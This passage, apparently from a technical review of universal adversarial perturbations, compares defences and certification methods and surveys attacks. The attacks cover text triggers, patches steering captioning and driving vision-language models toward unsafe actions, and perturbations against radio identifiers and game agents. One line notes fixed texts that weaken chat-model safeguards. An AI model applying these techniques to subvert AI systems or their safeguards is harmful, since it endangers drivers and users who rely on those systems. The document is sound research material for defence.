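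In *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018) ruled out computing a new universal perturbation for every batch of images because it would be far too slow, although it would keep training from depending on a fixed set of perturbations.

### Cleaning and detecting perturbed images

Akhtar and colleagues left the classifier unchanged and placed a second network, the rectifier, in front of it. The rectifier takes an image and returns an altered image of the same size. They trained it on clean and perturbed images so that the classifier would give the altered image the same label as the clean original.

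For each budget, they used 20 of the 25 perturbations for training and kept five for testing. To get more training examples with little computation, they summed random positive multiples of the 20 until the total reached the budget. This gave them 250 perturbations per budget.

Rectifying clean images sometimes lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 points, so the defence includes a detector that decides when to use the rectified version. The detector takes the difference between the rectifier's input and output, breaks it down into cosine waves, and passes the result to a support vector machine, a simple two-class classifier. If the detector finds no perturbation, the image classifier receives the original image.

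The table gives the defence rate, which is the defended system's accuracy on a mixture of clean and perturbed images divided by the classifier's accuracy on clean images.

| Network and budget | Detector accuracy | Defence rate, all test images | Defence rate, images first classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, $\ell_2$ | 94.6% | 97.4% | 94.8% |
| GoogLeNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 98.5% | 96.4% | 93.7% |
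| CaffeNet, $\ell_2$ | 98.1% | 96.4% | 93.6% |
| CaffeNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 97.8% | 95.2% | 92.5% |
| VGG-F, $\ell_2$ | 92.5% | 95.5% | 91.4% |
| VGG-F, $\ell_\infty$ | 98.6% | 92.2% | 87.9% |

These rates overstate the protection, because half of the test images are clean and an undefended network would score above 50%. In the last row, if the clean half kept all its correct labels, accuracy on the perturbed half would be about 76%, still a large recovery from perturbations that fool the undefended network at least 80% of the time. The defence rate dropped further, to between 73.8% and 94.8%, when the training and test perturbations came from different networks.

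The main weakness is the assumption that the attacker doesn't know about the defence. All the test perturbations came from running the 2016 algorithm on the undefended classifiers. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker with access to the rectifier could compute gradients through both networks and find stronger perturbations. They expected their detector to catch these more easily, but a perturbation that evades the detector reaches the classifier without rectification.

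*Universal Adversarial Training* cites earlier work in which attackers who knew about a cleaning network easily bypassed it, at least with perturbations made for single images. Low-frequency attacks later defeated several image-cleaning defences without using knowledge of them. The rectifier is therefore best seen as protection against an attacker who reuses known perturbations.

### Training against a changing perturbation

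Shafahi and colleagues instead trained the network and a single perturbation together. If $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|v\|_p \le \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_\theta(x_i + v).$$

Ordinary adversarial training uses a separate perturbation for each image:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \; \max_{\|v_i\|_p \le \epsilon} \ell_\theta(x_i + v_i).$$

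The attacker in the second objective can still choose the same vector for every image, so that objective's inner value is never lower than the first's. A network that resists all per-image attacks therefore also resists universal ones of the same size. But it also has to resist many perturbations that are useless to a universal attacker, which usually lowers its accuracy on clean images.

The universal version needs no inner search. For each batch of images, the algorithm takes one step in $\theta$ to lower the loss and one step in $v$ to raise it, then carries the updated $v$ over to the next batch. This takes twice as much computation as ordinary training, while adversarial training with seven PGD steps takes about four times as much as the universal version. A faster variant computes both gradients in the same backward pass, so it takes almost no more computation than ordinary training.

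Shafahi and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 8/255. They computed new universal perturbations for each trained network, so the attacker had full access to the defended model.

| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under a universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| Per-image perturbations, FGSM | 91.42% | 51.0% |
| Per-image perturbations, PGD | 87.25% | 86.1% |
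| Universal, sign-of-gradient steps | 93.50% | 91.8% |
| Universal, Adam steps | 94.28% | 91.6% |
| Universal, single backward pass | 93.5% | 86.1% |

A universal perturbation lowers the PGD-trained network's accuracy by only about one point. The universally trained networks score higher under this attack mainly because they are more accurate on clean images. They are much weaker against perturbations made for individual images. A 20-step PGD attack reduced accuracy to 17.21% after training with sign steps and to 2.57% after training with Adam steps.

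Universal training required little enough computation to be practical on ImageNet, where the perturbation budget was 10. It raised AlexNet's accuracy under a universal perturbation from 3.9% to 42.0%, while its clean-image accuracy fell from 56.4% to 49.5%. The single-pass variant reached only 28.3% under attack. For ResNet-101, universal training raised accuracy under attack from 7.23% to 74.43%. Shafahi and colleagues stated that no ImageNet network at the time could resist per-image attacks with such a large budget.

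Mummadi and colleagues questioned whether a perturbation that changes by one step per batch can adapt quickly enough as the network's weights change. Their method, shared adversarial training, splits each batch into groups called heaps and uses several PGD steps to compute a new perturbation for each heap. Heaps of one image give ordinary adversarial training. If two heaps merge, the attacker must use one vector for both, so the maximum loss it can cause never rises. Larger heaps therefore bring the training problem closer to the universal one, with the same amount of computation per batch.

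They measured robustness as the smallest $\ell_\infty$ budget, out of 255, at which they could find a universal perturbation that caused a 75% error rate. The table shows some of their results for a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 and a wide residual network on 200 ImageNet classes.

| Data and training | Accuracy on clean images | Budget for 75% errors |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 93.25% | 14.9 |
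| CIFAR-10, per-image perturbations | 89.07% | 42.1 |
| CIFAR-10, heaps of 64 | 93.36% | 22.7 |
| CIFAR-10, heaps of 64, stronger training | 89.94% | 44.1 |
| ImageNet classes, ordinary | 77.57% | 8.4 |
| ImageNet classes, per-image perturbations | 71.84% | 23.9 |
| ImageNet classes, heaps of 32 | 77.41% | 14.9 |
| ImageNet classes, heaps of 32, stronger training | 72.74% | 25.6 |

Shared training gave a useful gain in robustness without reducing accuracy, and it about tripled the original robustness when accuracy fell by 3 to 5 points. Its advantage over ordinary adversarial training was smaller, roughly 5 units on CIFAR-10 at the same accuracy. The measurements are also noisy. In one ImageNet series, raising the training budget from 6 to 8 lowered the measured robustness from 17.4 to 12.7. Each robustness value is only an upper limit, because the search may have missed a smaller perturbation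 that fools the model.

Both kinds of adversarial training were clearly better than the 2016 approach of retraining on perturbations computed in advance. They were also faster, taking 189 seconds per epoch instead of 3,118. The universal perturbations that still fooled the defended networks were plainly visible. For the CIFAR-10 networks trained with the largest budgets, they hid the object so well that a person couldn't have identified it.

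Mummadi and colleagues also found that resistance to universal perturbations does not guarantee resistance to per-image ones. They trained networks to label every pixel of a street scene, then looked for perturbations that made the output match a different scene. With per-image training, the attacker needed a budget of up to 11 for a perturbation tailored to one image and up to 62.5 for a universal one. Shared training lowered the first figure to 5.9 and raised the second to 111.7.

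One proposed explanation is that a universal perturbation can only add patterns from the target scene, because the attacker doesn't know which image it will be applied to, while a perturbation made for one image can also erase existing edges. On this account, shared adversarial training mostly trains the network to ignore added patterns. This fits the 2020 finding that a universal perturbation acts as a strong feature that outweighs the image.

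The undefended ImageNet network assigned nearly all perturbed images to a single class, while the defended networks spread their errors over many classes. Mummadi and colleagues therefore suggested using defended networks to re-examine Jetley and colleagues' claim that the vulnerable directions are also those needed for accurate classification.

Researchers have continued to develop training defences, including the one in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025). Attacks have also improved. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues optimised a perturbation against a changing set of models and data instead of one fixed network, which is close to universal adversarial training from the attacker's side. The 2018 tables report accuracy under weaker attacks, so their figures are probably too high for current attacks.

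### Reducing curvature

If curved decision boundaries cause universal perturbations, flattening the boundaries should make a network more robust. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) developed a training method that does this directly. They had noticed that fine-tuning a network on adversarial examples greatly reduced the curvature of its loss around each image, and wanted to know whether the lower curvature caused the robustness.

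They approximated the loss near an image by a quadratic function. Let $g$ be its gradient, $\nu$ the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian, and $c$ the rise in loss needed to change the label. For positive $\nu$, the shortest perturbation $r^*$ that fools the network then satisfies

$$\|r^*\|_2 \ge \frac{\|g\|_2}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|_2^2}} - 1\right).$$

With $\|g\|_2 = c = 1$, the right-hand side is close to 1 when $\nu$ is close to 0, 0.5 when $\nu = 4$, and 0.33 when $\nu = 12$. The bound is exact when the gradient points along the most curved direction, because the slope and the curvature then raise the loss in the same direction.

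The training method adds a penalty on the change in gradient over a short distance $h$:

$$\ell(x) + \gamma\,\big\|\nabla \ell(x + hz) - \nabla \ell(x)\big\|_2^2,$$

where $z$ is the sign of the gradient scaled to unit length and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the penalty. Measuring the change over a distance avoids the problem that ReLU networks have no curvature inside each linear piece. The penalty takes two backward passes, compared with around ten for a strong attack during adversarial training, and 20 epochs of fine-tuning were enough.

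| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training | Curvature penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean images | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, under attack | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| Wide ResNet, clean images | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| Wide ResNet, under attack | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

The attack was 20-step PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8. Running it for 100 steps lowered the wide network's accuracy only to 41.1%, and an attack that doesn't use gradients lowered it to 44.5%. So the robustness doesn't seem to come from misleading gradients.

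All of these attacks compute a separate perturbation for each image, so the results do not show how well the method protects against universal perturbations. By the 2017 theorem, a fourfold reduction in curvature should roughly double the length of a universal perturbation. But the theorem concerns directions in which the boundary curves for many images at once, while the penalty acts along each image's own gradient. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that curvature also fell overall, which makes some protection plausible. Testing these networks with universal perturbations would also test the curvature explanation.

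### Certifying many inputs together

Verification methods try to prove that no perturbation within the budget changes the label. A failed attack does not prove this, because a better one might succeed. A common verification method, interval bound propagation, starts with the range of values each pixel can take and computes the range of every unit, layer by layer. An input is certified if the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class.

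The ranges can be much too wide. Suppose $a$ and $b$ both lie between 0 and 1. A unit that computes $a - b$ has the range −1 to 1. If a unit in the next layer adds $b$ back, the method gives it the range −1 to 2, although its value is always $a$. The method can therefore fail to certify a network that is safe.

Certifying each input separately can also underestimate accuracy against universal perturbations. Consider a classifier that labels numbers by their sign, with the correctly classified inputs 1 and −1 and a perturbation budget of 1.5. Adding −1.5 changes the label of the first input, and adding 1.5 changes the label of the second, so neither can be certified and the certified accuracy is 0%. But any single perturbation that changes one label moves the other input further from zero, so the worst-case accuracy against a universal perturbation is 50%.

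*Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first certification method that takes the shared perturbation into account. Linear relaxation replaces each input's margin, here the correct class's lead over the others, with a linear function of $v$ that never exceeds it. Mixed integer linear programming, which optimises a linear objective when some variables must be whole numbers, then searches for the $v$ within the budget that makes as many of these functions negative as possible. In the example, the margins $1 + v$ and $1 - v$ always add up to 2, so at least one is positive.

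Zeng and colleagues also derived error bounds for the whole population of images from a certified random batch. This works because the certificate covers every vector, including the worst one for the population, which is fixed before the batch is drawn. With 100 random images, there is a 95% chance that this vector's error rate on the batch is no more than about 12 percentage points below its rate on the population. Adding 12 points to the certified worst error on the batch therefore gives a bound for the population with 95% confidence. Zeng and colleagues used their certificates to compare defences and to detect the target classes of backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted during training.

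### Training networks that can be certified

Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, trained networks specifically for this kind of certificate. Their method, CITRUS, relies on the fact that a universal perturbation has to fool more than one input. For each image $x_j$ in a batch, it computes a perturbation $v_j$ that attacks that image. It then trains every other image to resist $v_j$, using the loss

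$$\sum_{j \ne i} \ell_{\mathrm{IBP}}(x_i + v_j,\, y_i,\, \tau),$$

where $y_i$ is the correct label and $\ell_{\mathrm{IBP}}$ is a loss computed from interval bounds on a small box of half-width $\tau$ around $x_i + v_j$. An image never has to resist its own perturbation. In the example with the inputs 1 and −1, each input's perturbation is harmless to the other, so the training has little to correct. Ordinary certified training would try to protect both inputs from both perturbations.

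The experiments mostly used CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network, and $\ell_\infty$ budgets. The certified accuracy in the table is the lowest accuracy the verifier could guarantee for a group of five images under one shared perturbation, averaged over the test set. For comparison, the last two columns show the existing method with the highest certified accuracy in each setting.

| Data and budget | CITRUS, clean | CITRUS, certified | Best per-input method, clean | Best per-input method, certified |
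|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.27% | 98.41% | 99.19% | 98.65% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.04% | 95.61% | 98.75% | 95.37% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.45% | 66.98% | 79.76% | 66.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 63.12% | 39.88% | 52.38% | 41.57% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 35.62% | 26.27% | 28.98% | 24.71% |

CITRUS mainly improves accuracy on clean images. Its certified accuracy is higher in three of the five settings and lower in two, always by less than 2 points. When Xu and Singh also trained the network against a separate perturbation for each CIFAR-10 image, with a budget of 8/255, clean accuracy fell from 63.12% to 50.24%, while certified accuracy against universal perturbations rose only from 39.88% to 40.06%.

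Using groups of five makes the certificates conservative, because the worst vector can differ between groups, while a real universal attacker has to use one vector for all images. The average certified accuracy over groups is therefore no higher than the lowest accuracy that a single vector could cause on the whole test set. Larger groups could give a tighter guarantee if the verifier could handle them.

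On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, networks trained without certified methods had a certified accuracy against universal perturbations of 0.0% after PGD training, 0.87% after universal adversarial training and 1.51% after a later variant that uses a separate perturbation for each class. These figures are lower bounds, so the networks' actual accuracy under universal perturbations may be much higher. After universal adversarial training, networks kept more than 91% accuracy under Shafahi and colleagues' attacks. For comparable networks, the true worst-case accuracy could therefore lie anywhere between 0.87% and about 91%. Narrowing that gap with certified training currently means accepting about 63% accuracy on clean images instead of 94%.

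### Attacks with more freedom

Xu and Singh warn that a universal guarantee could give a false sense of security where attackers can compute a perturbation for each input. The guarantee can fail even if attackers can choose only the sign of a fixed perturbation for each input. In the example with the inputs 1 and −1, an attacker with this choice fools both with a step of size 1.5. The universal certificate of 50% therefore doesn't hold for a universal direction, the simplest subspace-restricted attack.

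A robustness guarantee for each individual input also covers attacks restricted to a subspace, as long as they stay within the same perturbation budget. Empirical robustness is less reliable, because an attack in a well-chosen subspace can use perturbations that training rarely included. In 2019 experiments, adversarially trained ImageNet networks were about as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as ordinary ones. In 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that smaller changes per pixel value could fool their CLIP classifier at higher image resolutions, even after adversarial training.

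## 2017–2026: universal perturbations beyond image classifiers

Most of the evidence so far comes from convolutional networks that sort photographs into a fixed set of classes, but the phenomenon is not limited to them. Perturbations computed directly on vision transformers fooled them on 83% to 93% of images, and a single direction greatly increased the errors of neural channel decoders. Since 2017, researchers have also found universal perturbations for networks that label pixels, transcribe speech, classify text, describe pictures, steer cars and play games. These attacks differ in what they keep fixed, and few of the tests took place outside a computer.

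### What "the same perturbation" means

The 2016 definition adds one vector to every input and counts how many labels change. This requires inputs of equal size and outputs that are labels. A more general definition has a fixed object $v$, a rule $T_v$ for applying it to an input, and a measure $D$ of how far the output moves:

$$\mathbb{P}_{x \sim \mu}\big(D(f(T_v(x)),\, f(x)) > \tau\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

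For an image classifier, $T_v(x) = x + v$, and $D$ is 1 if the label changes and 0 otherwise. Any threshold $0 \le \tau < 1$ then gives the original definition.

In 2017, Metzen and colleagues extended universal perturbations to segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image. The attacker still adds one array of pixel values to every image, and only the measure of success, $D$, needs to change. It becomes either the share of pixels whose label changes or how closely the output matches a scene the attacker has chosen.

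A patch changes the rule $T_v$ instead. The attacker replaces part of the image with a fixed pattern $p$:

$$T_p(x) = (1 - M) \odot x + M \odot p,$$

where the mask $M$ is 1 under the patch and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The change to the image, $M \odot (p - x)$, depends on what the patch covers, so the attacker is not adding a fixed vector. What stays the same is the content of the patch. If the patch also stays in one place, every change lies in the subspace of the pixel values it covers.

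A patch can change its pixels to any valid value, so it is usually easy to see, but the large change can make up for the small area. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers 5% of a 224 by 224 image. Godfrey and colleagues' formula for random sets of pixels suggests that changing 5% of the values by the full range works about as well as changing every value by 5% of the range, which is about 13 on the usual scale of 255 and slightly more than the standard budget of 10. The comparison is rough, because the formula is for scattered pixels and separate perturbations for each image.

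Patches can also work when printed on paper, where an attacker cannot edit individual pixel values. Brown and colleagues showed in 2017 that printed patterns could reliably fool image classifiers in the real world, according to *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025). A printed pattern has to work from different angles and distances and in different light, so attackers randomly vary these conditions during optimisation and minimise the average loss, a method called expectation over transformation.

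Neekhara and colleagues extended universal perturbations to speech recognition in 2019. A sound recording is a list of numbers, so the attacker can add $v$ to it. But recordings differ in length and speech can start at any moment, so the rule must specify where $v$ begins and what happens when $v$ is shorter than the recording. The output is a sentence, so one wrong letter could count as a change. A useful $D$ is the share of characters that differ, with a threshold high enough to exclude trivial mistakes.

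Text fits the original definition less well, because you can't add a small number to a word. Wallace and colleagues (2019) instead used triggers, short texts that the attacker inserts unchanged into every input. The natural budget is the number of inserted words instead of a norm. The triggers worked on text classifiers and on GPT-2, an early language model, where a few fixed words at the start could lead to racist output. Researchers have since found fixed texts that weaken the safeguards of chat models across many requests.

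The geometric explanations do not carry over directly to text. They describe how far an input must move in a continuous space to cross a decision boundary, but inserting words changes the input in discrete steps and makes it longer. A single trigger can also affect many inputs to a language model, but this is not evidence that the model has correlated boundary normals or shared curvature.

### Captions and vision-language models

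Vision-language models take an image and produce text. Many of them process images with a vision transformer, in which a mechanism called attention sets how much each image patch influences the others.

*CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) attacked BLIP, a model that writes captions for images. It adapted Patch-Fool, an attack that makes a separate perturbation for each image and targets the patches that receive the most attention. Using 20 photographs from Flickr30k, it found the patch positions that most often ranked highest for attention across the batch, then optimised one set of pixel values for those positions to make BLIP write "a picture of a" followed by a chosen word. The attacker needs the model's weights and gradients, but not its training data.

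Parekh reports success rates of 94% to 96% when the attack changed seven patches of 16 by 16 pixels, or 1.2% of the image. For the word "pillow", the success rate was 76% with three patches, 86% with five and 98% with seven. For "dough", it was 24% with three patches and 80% with five. When the attack instead scattered its changes across the image, it had to alter 25% to 35% of the pixels for similar results.

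This evidence is preliminary. The test set had only 50 images, so a rate of 94% means 47 successes, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 84% to 98%. The manuscript's references still contain placeholder names. The manuscript describes the changes as hard to see, but Patch-Fool does not limit how much each pixel can change, so the altered squares can be obvious. The experiments cover only BLIP, so they do not show whether the same patches would control another captioning model.

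Fernandez and colleagues did test transfer. They attacked Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, three vision-language models for driving that look at camera images and recommend an action in words. The attacker could send images to the models and read the answers but had no access to their weights. They ran the tests in CARLA, a driving simulator. In one scenario, a car drove at 30 km/h towards a pedestrian crossing, with a patch on a bus shelter beside the road. In the other, it drove along a motorway at 85 km/h past a patch on a billboard.

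To optimise a patch from text answers, the researchers compared each answer with a target sentence, such as an instruction to the driver to accelerate because the road was clear. A text encoder turned both sentences into vectors, and the loss was 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors. They minimised it with natural evolution strategies, the gradient-estimation method from the 2018 black-box attacks. Each of the 150 iterations tested 40 versions of the patch, which gives the reported total of about 6,000 queries. They also averaged the loss over five slightly altered copies of each version, so the total would be 30,000 if every copy needed its own query.

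The table gives the share of video frames at the crossing in which each model recommended the unsafe action.

| Patch optimised on | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |
| All three models | 64.3% | 69.8% | 63.5% |

The patches transferred well, and on the motorway the rates were 2 to 4 points higher. These results are much better than the 12.7% to 32.3% for perturbations transferred from convolutional classifiers to vision transformers, but those perturbations had to stay almost invisible, while a patch can change its pixels by the full range.

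The patch optimised on LeapVAD alone did at least as well on every model as the patch optimised on all three, which should have been the best choice against an unknown model. This suggests that the joint search stopped well short of the best shared patch. The differences are uncertain, because each rate comes from five drives with 8 to 12 frames each. The margin of error would be about 13 points if the frames were independent, and it is probably larger because frames from the same drive resemble each other.

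Fernandez and colleagues attribute transfer mainly to similar image encoders. They group Dolphins and LeapVAD together because both use CLIP-based encoders, and describe OmniDrive as partly isolated. The raw success rates do not support this grouping well. The LeapVAD patch worked better on OmniDrive than on Dolphins, and slightly better than on LeapVAD itself. The published transfer rate from LeapVAD to OmniDrive is 0.85, but the paper's formula, which divides by the success rate on the source model, gives 1.01.

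The result tables also include no rates for drives without a patch or with an ordinary advertisement in its place. If a model sometimes recommends accelerating even without an adversarial patch, that would raise all the success rates. Combining the three models' predictions reduced the success rates by 8 to 15 points, but some attacks still succeeded.

### One perturbation for a driving video

Attacks on driving systems are tested on recordings, in simulators or on roads. On a recording, a wrong steering command doesn't change the next image. A simulator can include that effect, but it shows the attacker's pattern under controlled conditions. Only a physical test includes the effects of the printer, the weather and the car's own camera.

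In *UniAda*, Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026) used recordings to attack networks that turn camera images directly into steering and acceleration values. They aimed to make the car steer right and speed up at the same time. Such networks have no classes, so they counted an attack as successful if the output moved by more than a chosen amount in the intended direction.

UniAda minimises a weighted sum of a steering loss and an acceleration loss over all frames of a video. If the weights stay equal, the easier goal can dominate the perturbation, so the attack adjusts them as it runs, giving more weight to whichever loss is falling more slowly. In one example, the acceleration error rose quickly at first while the steering error stayed small. The attack then shifted weight to steering, and the steering error rose too.

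The test used 14 short videos of 15 to 66 frames. CILRS and CILR, two related networks, received simulated images with a pixel budget of 2 out of 255. MotionTransformer received real driving images with a budget of 5.

| Network | Average steering error | Average speed error | Frames with steering error above 3.5° | Frames with steering error above 14° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CILRS | 29.2° | 22.3 km/h | 96.3% | 89.5% |
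| CILR | 25.6° | 19.6 km/h | 90.5% | 75.3% |
| MotionTransformer | 3.54° | 11.0 km/h | 33.5% | 12.3% |

MotionTransformer was much harder to steer off course, despite the larger budget. Its input also includes optical flow, an estimate of how objects move between frames, and the attack left the optical flow unchanged. The networks received different videos, so the results don't show whether real images or optical flow made MotionTransformer harder to steer.

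These perturbations are universal only in a narrow sense, because Zhang and colleagues computed a new one for each video and tested it on the same frames they had fitted it to. The 2016 perturbations, by contrast, had to work on new images. An attacker on the road wouldn't have the frames in advance, and the experiment doesn't show how well a perturbation fitted to one drive would work on the next.

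On CILRS, UniAda's shared perturbation caused an average steering error of 29.2°. Among attacks that perturbed each image separately, FGSM caused an error of 1.0° and a stronger attack caused 16.6°. The best separate perturbations can never do worse than the best shared one, so these results show that the competing attacks were poorly optimised for this task, not that sharing a perturbation makes it stronger. The search that attacked steering alone also fell short, reaching only 23.7° although the joint perturbation was available to it.

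Zhang and colleagues applied perturbations computed on CILRS to CILR. The two networks have nearly the same design and training data, and CILRS differs mainly in having an extra output that predicts speed. Even so, they described transfer as weak for UniAda and for the two competing attacks they tested. They suggested that the perturbations relied too closely on the internal structure of one network. A change of only 2 out of 255 per pixel value may also leave little room for error when the second network responds slightly differently.

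### Identifying radio transmitters

Radio identification is a useful test of whether universal perturbations depend on convolution, because researchers have used several kinds of network for the same task. Small manufacturing differences make each transmitter distort its signal slightly differently, and a network can learn to check which device sent a message from these distortions.

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded signals from two groups of ten devices that use LoRa, a low-power radio system. They trained convolutional networks and two kinds of recurrent network, LSTM and GRU, which process a signal as a sequence and carry information from one step to the next. They computed universal perturbations with the 2016 algorithm.

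Perturbation size here means the perturbation's power relative to the signal's, in decibels, so a perturbation at −30 dB has one thousandth of the signal's power. At that level, a perturbation computed with a different network and separately collected data caused an LSTM to misidentify 88.2% of packets.

The rates level off at 90% however strong the perturbation is, because a strong universal perturbation makes the network assign every packet to the same device. With ten devices, the packets that came from that device are still classified correctly. The same dominant-label effect occurs on ImageNet.

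Recurrent networks were more vulnerable than convolutional ones. An attacker with full access to the network could make an LSTM misidentify about 80% of packets with a universal perturbation at −40 dB. Reaching 83.8% on the convolutional network required −16 dB, or about 250 times as much power. At −40 dB, perturbations made for individual packets fooled both the LSTM and the GRU almost every time, while the universal perturbation fooled the GRU on about 60% of packets.

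The next table shows how perturbations transfer between six networks. CNN2 is CNN1 with two layers removed, and LSTM2 and GRU2 are smaller versions of LSTM1 and GRU1. Each column is for the network used to compute the perturbation, and each rate is the share of packets that the attacked network misidentified.

| Network attacked | From CNN1 | From CNN2 | From LSTM1 | From LSTM2 | From GRU1 | From GRU2 |
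|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN1 | 90% | 52.3% | 68.4% | 78.5% | 78% | 86.8% |
| CNN2 | 57.4% | 89.9% | 66.8% | 49.4% | 72.9% | 87.1% |
| LSTM1 | 81.2% | 86.1% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90.1% |
| LSTM2 | 80.2% | 80.4% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| GRU1 | 74.2% | 74.5% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| GRU2 | 64.6% | 68.5% | 90.1% | 87.2% | 90% | 90% |

Ma and colleagues attribute the pattern to the similarity of the networks, since perturbations transferred almost perfectly between the two recurrent types. This explanation doesn't fit the convolutional networks. A perturbation computed on CNN2 fooled CNN1 on only 52.3% of packets, although the two differ by two layers, while one computed on GRU2 fooled CNN1 on 86.8%. The paper doesn't report the strength of the perturbations in this comparison, and many rates are at the 90% ceiling, which hides any differences between those pairs.

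Timing matters because the attacker has to add the perturbation to a signal that is already being transmitted. A LoRa packet begins with eight identical pulses. Ma and colleagues assumed that the attacker listens to the first two to work out when the packet started, then starts transmitting after a further delay of up to a millisecond. With their settings, each pulse lasts about a millisecond, so the perturbation covers roughly 63% to 75% of the eight pulses. It worked less well than a complete, perfectly aligned perturbation, but better than one sent continuously without alignment. Transmitting at higher power made up for much of the loss.

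The next experiment combined these difficulties. The attacker prepared the perturbation using one group of devices, and the target network identified the other group on later days. With a GRU as the attacker's network and a convolutional target, the perturbation caused errors on 81.7% of packets at −18 dB (the paper's conclusion gives 80.5%), far more than noise of the same power. In a separate test, perturbations prepared from August recordings were about as effective on recordings from the following December and January.

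Ma and colleagues used signals from real devices but added the perturbation on a computer. They added it to the network's input, a processed spectrogram that shows the strength of each frequency over time. A transmitted perturbation would not simply add to the spectrogram, because overlapping radio waves can strengthen or cancel each other depending on their phases. A test over the air would also have to include the path from the attacker's antenna to the receiver. The results show that the networks share vulnerable directions, but not that an attacker could produce the perturbations by radio.

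### A subspace from an agent's value estimate

An agent that plays a game or controls a robot sees a long series of images, and each action affects what it sees next. A perturbation that does little harm on any one frame can therefore still ruin the outcome. *CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attacks DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment. DreamerV3 combines each new image with its memory of earlier ones to form an internal state. Its actor uses this state to choose actions, and its critic uses it to estimate future reward.

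DreamerV3 receives 64 by 64 colour images, each with 12,288 values. The attack confines its perturbations to a 32-dimensional subspace, which Wang and colleagues built in four steps before the attack.

1. Let the trained agent act normally for 200 steps, so that its internal state settles.
2. For each of 600 frames, use eight steps of projected gradient descent to find a perturbation that lowers the critic's estimate.
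3. Write the 600 perturbations as the rows of a matrix with 12,288 columns.
4. Keep the 32 leading right singular vectors as the columns of a matrix $V$.

The last two steps resemble the 2016 analysis of boundary normals, but they use directions that lower the value estimate instead of directions that change a label. DreamerV3's critic assigns probabilities $p_k$ to a series of value ranges, numbered from lowest to highest. The attack lowers the average range number, $\sum_k k\,p_k$, which shifts probability towards lower values.

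During the attack, the perturbation at frame $t$ is $\delta_t = V\alpha_t$, so the attacker searches over the 32 numbers in $\alpha_t$. The method computes the gradient for all pixels, multiplies it by $V^\top$ to keep the part in the subspace, and takes eight steps to find the best coefficients $\alpha_t^\star$ for the current frame. It then combines them with the previous ones:

$$\alpha_t = 0.75\,\alpha_{t-1} + 0.25\,\alpha_t^\star.$$

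If a coefficient's best value jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the attack uses 0.25 on the first frame, about 0.44 on the second and 0.58 on the third. This makes the perturbation change gradually. The perturbation still cannot alter any pixel value by more than 24/255.

The subspace attack can reproduce a fixed universal perturbation by keeping $\alpha_t$ constant, but only if that perturbation lies in the chosen 32 dimensions. The next table compares the two at the same budget. It also includes MAD, an attack that computes a new perturbation for each frame using all the pixels. The values are average total rewards, so a lower value means a stronger attack.

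| Task | No attack | One fixed perturbation | MAD, new perturbation per frame | Value-subspace attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated walking robot | 952.25 | 730.86 | 934.71 | 703.97 |
| Pong | 21.0 | 18.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Crafter, a survival game | 10.10 | 7.10 | 8.10 | 7.10 |

The subspace attack was much stronger than the fixed perturbation on Pong, slightly stronger on the walking task, and equal to it on Crafter. On Crafter it also changed the images far less. Its images scored 0.970 on a standard measure of similarity to the originals (1 means identical), compared with 0.527 for the fixed perturbation.

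The comparison does not isolate the effect of the subspace, because the attacks optimised different objectives. The fixed perturbation and MAD were designed to change the agent's action probabilities, while the subspace attack was designed to lower the critic's estimate. A fixed perturbation optimised to lower the same estimate would have been a better comparison.

MAD barely affected the walking robot, even though it can vary its perturbation from frame to frame and the fixed perturbation was among its options. Changing the next action as much as possible is evidently a poor way to reduce the total reward on that task. A constant push in one direction may harm an agent with memory more than a series of larger but unrelated disturbances.

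Further tests on the walking task support the choice of directions. The full attack reduced the reward by 26.07%. Using a random 32-dimensional subspace reduced it by 6.90%, as expected, because such a subspace captures only about 5% of a gradient's length. Using a subspace built from the agent's prediction of its immediate reward reduced it by even less, 4.84%. When the perturbation no longer had to change gradually between frames, the reward was almost the same, but the perturbation varied nearly three times as much from frame to frame.

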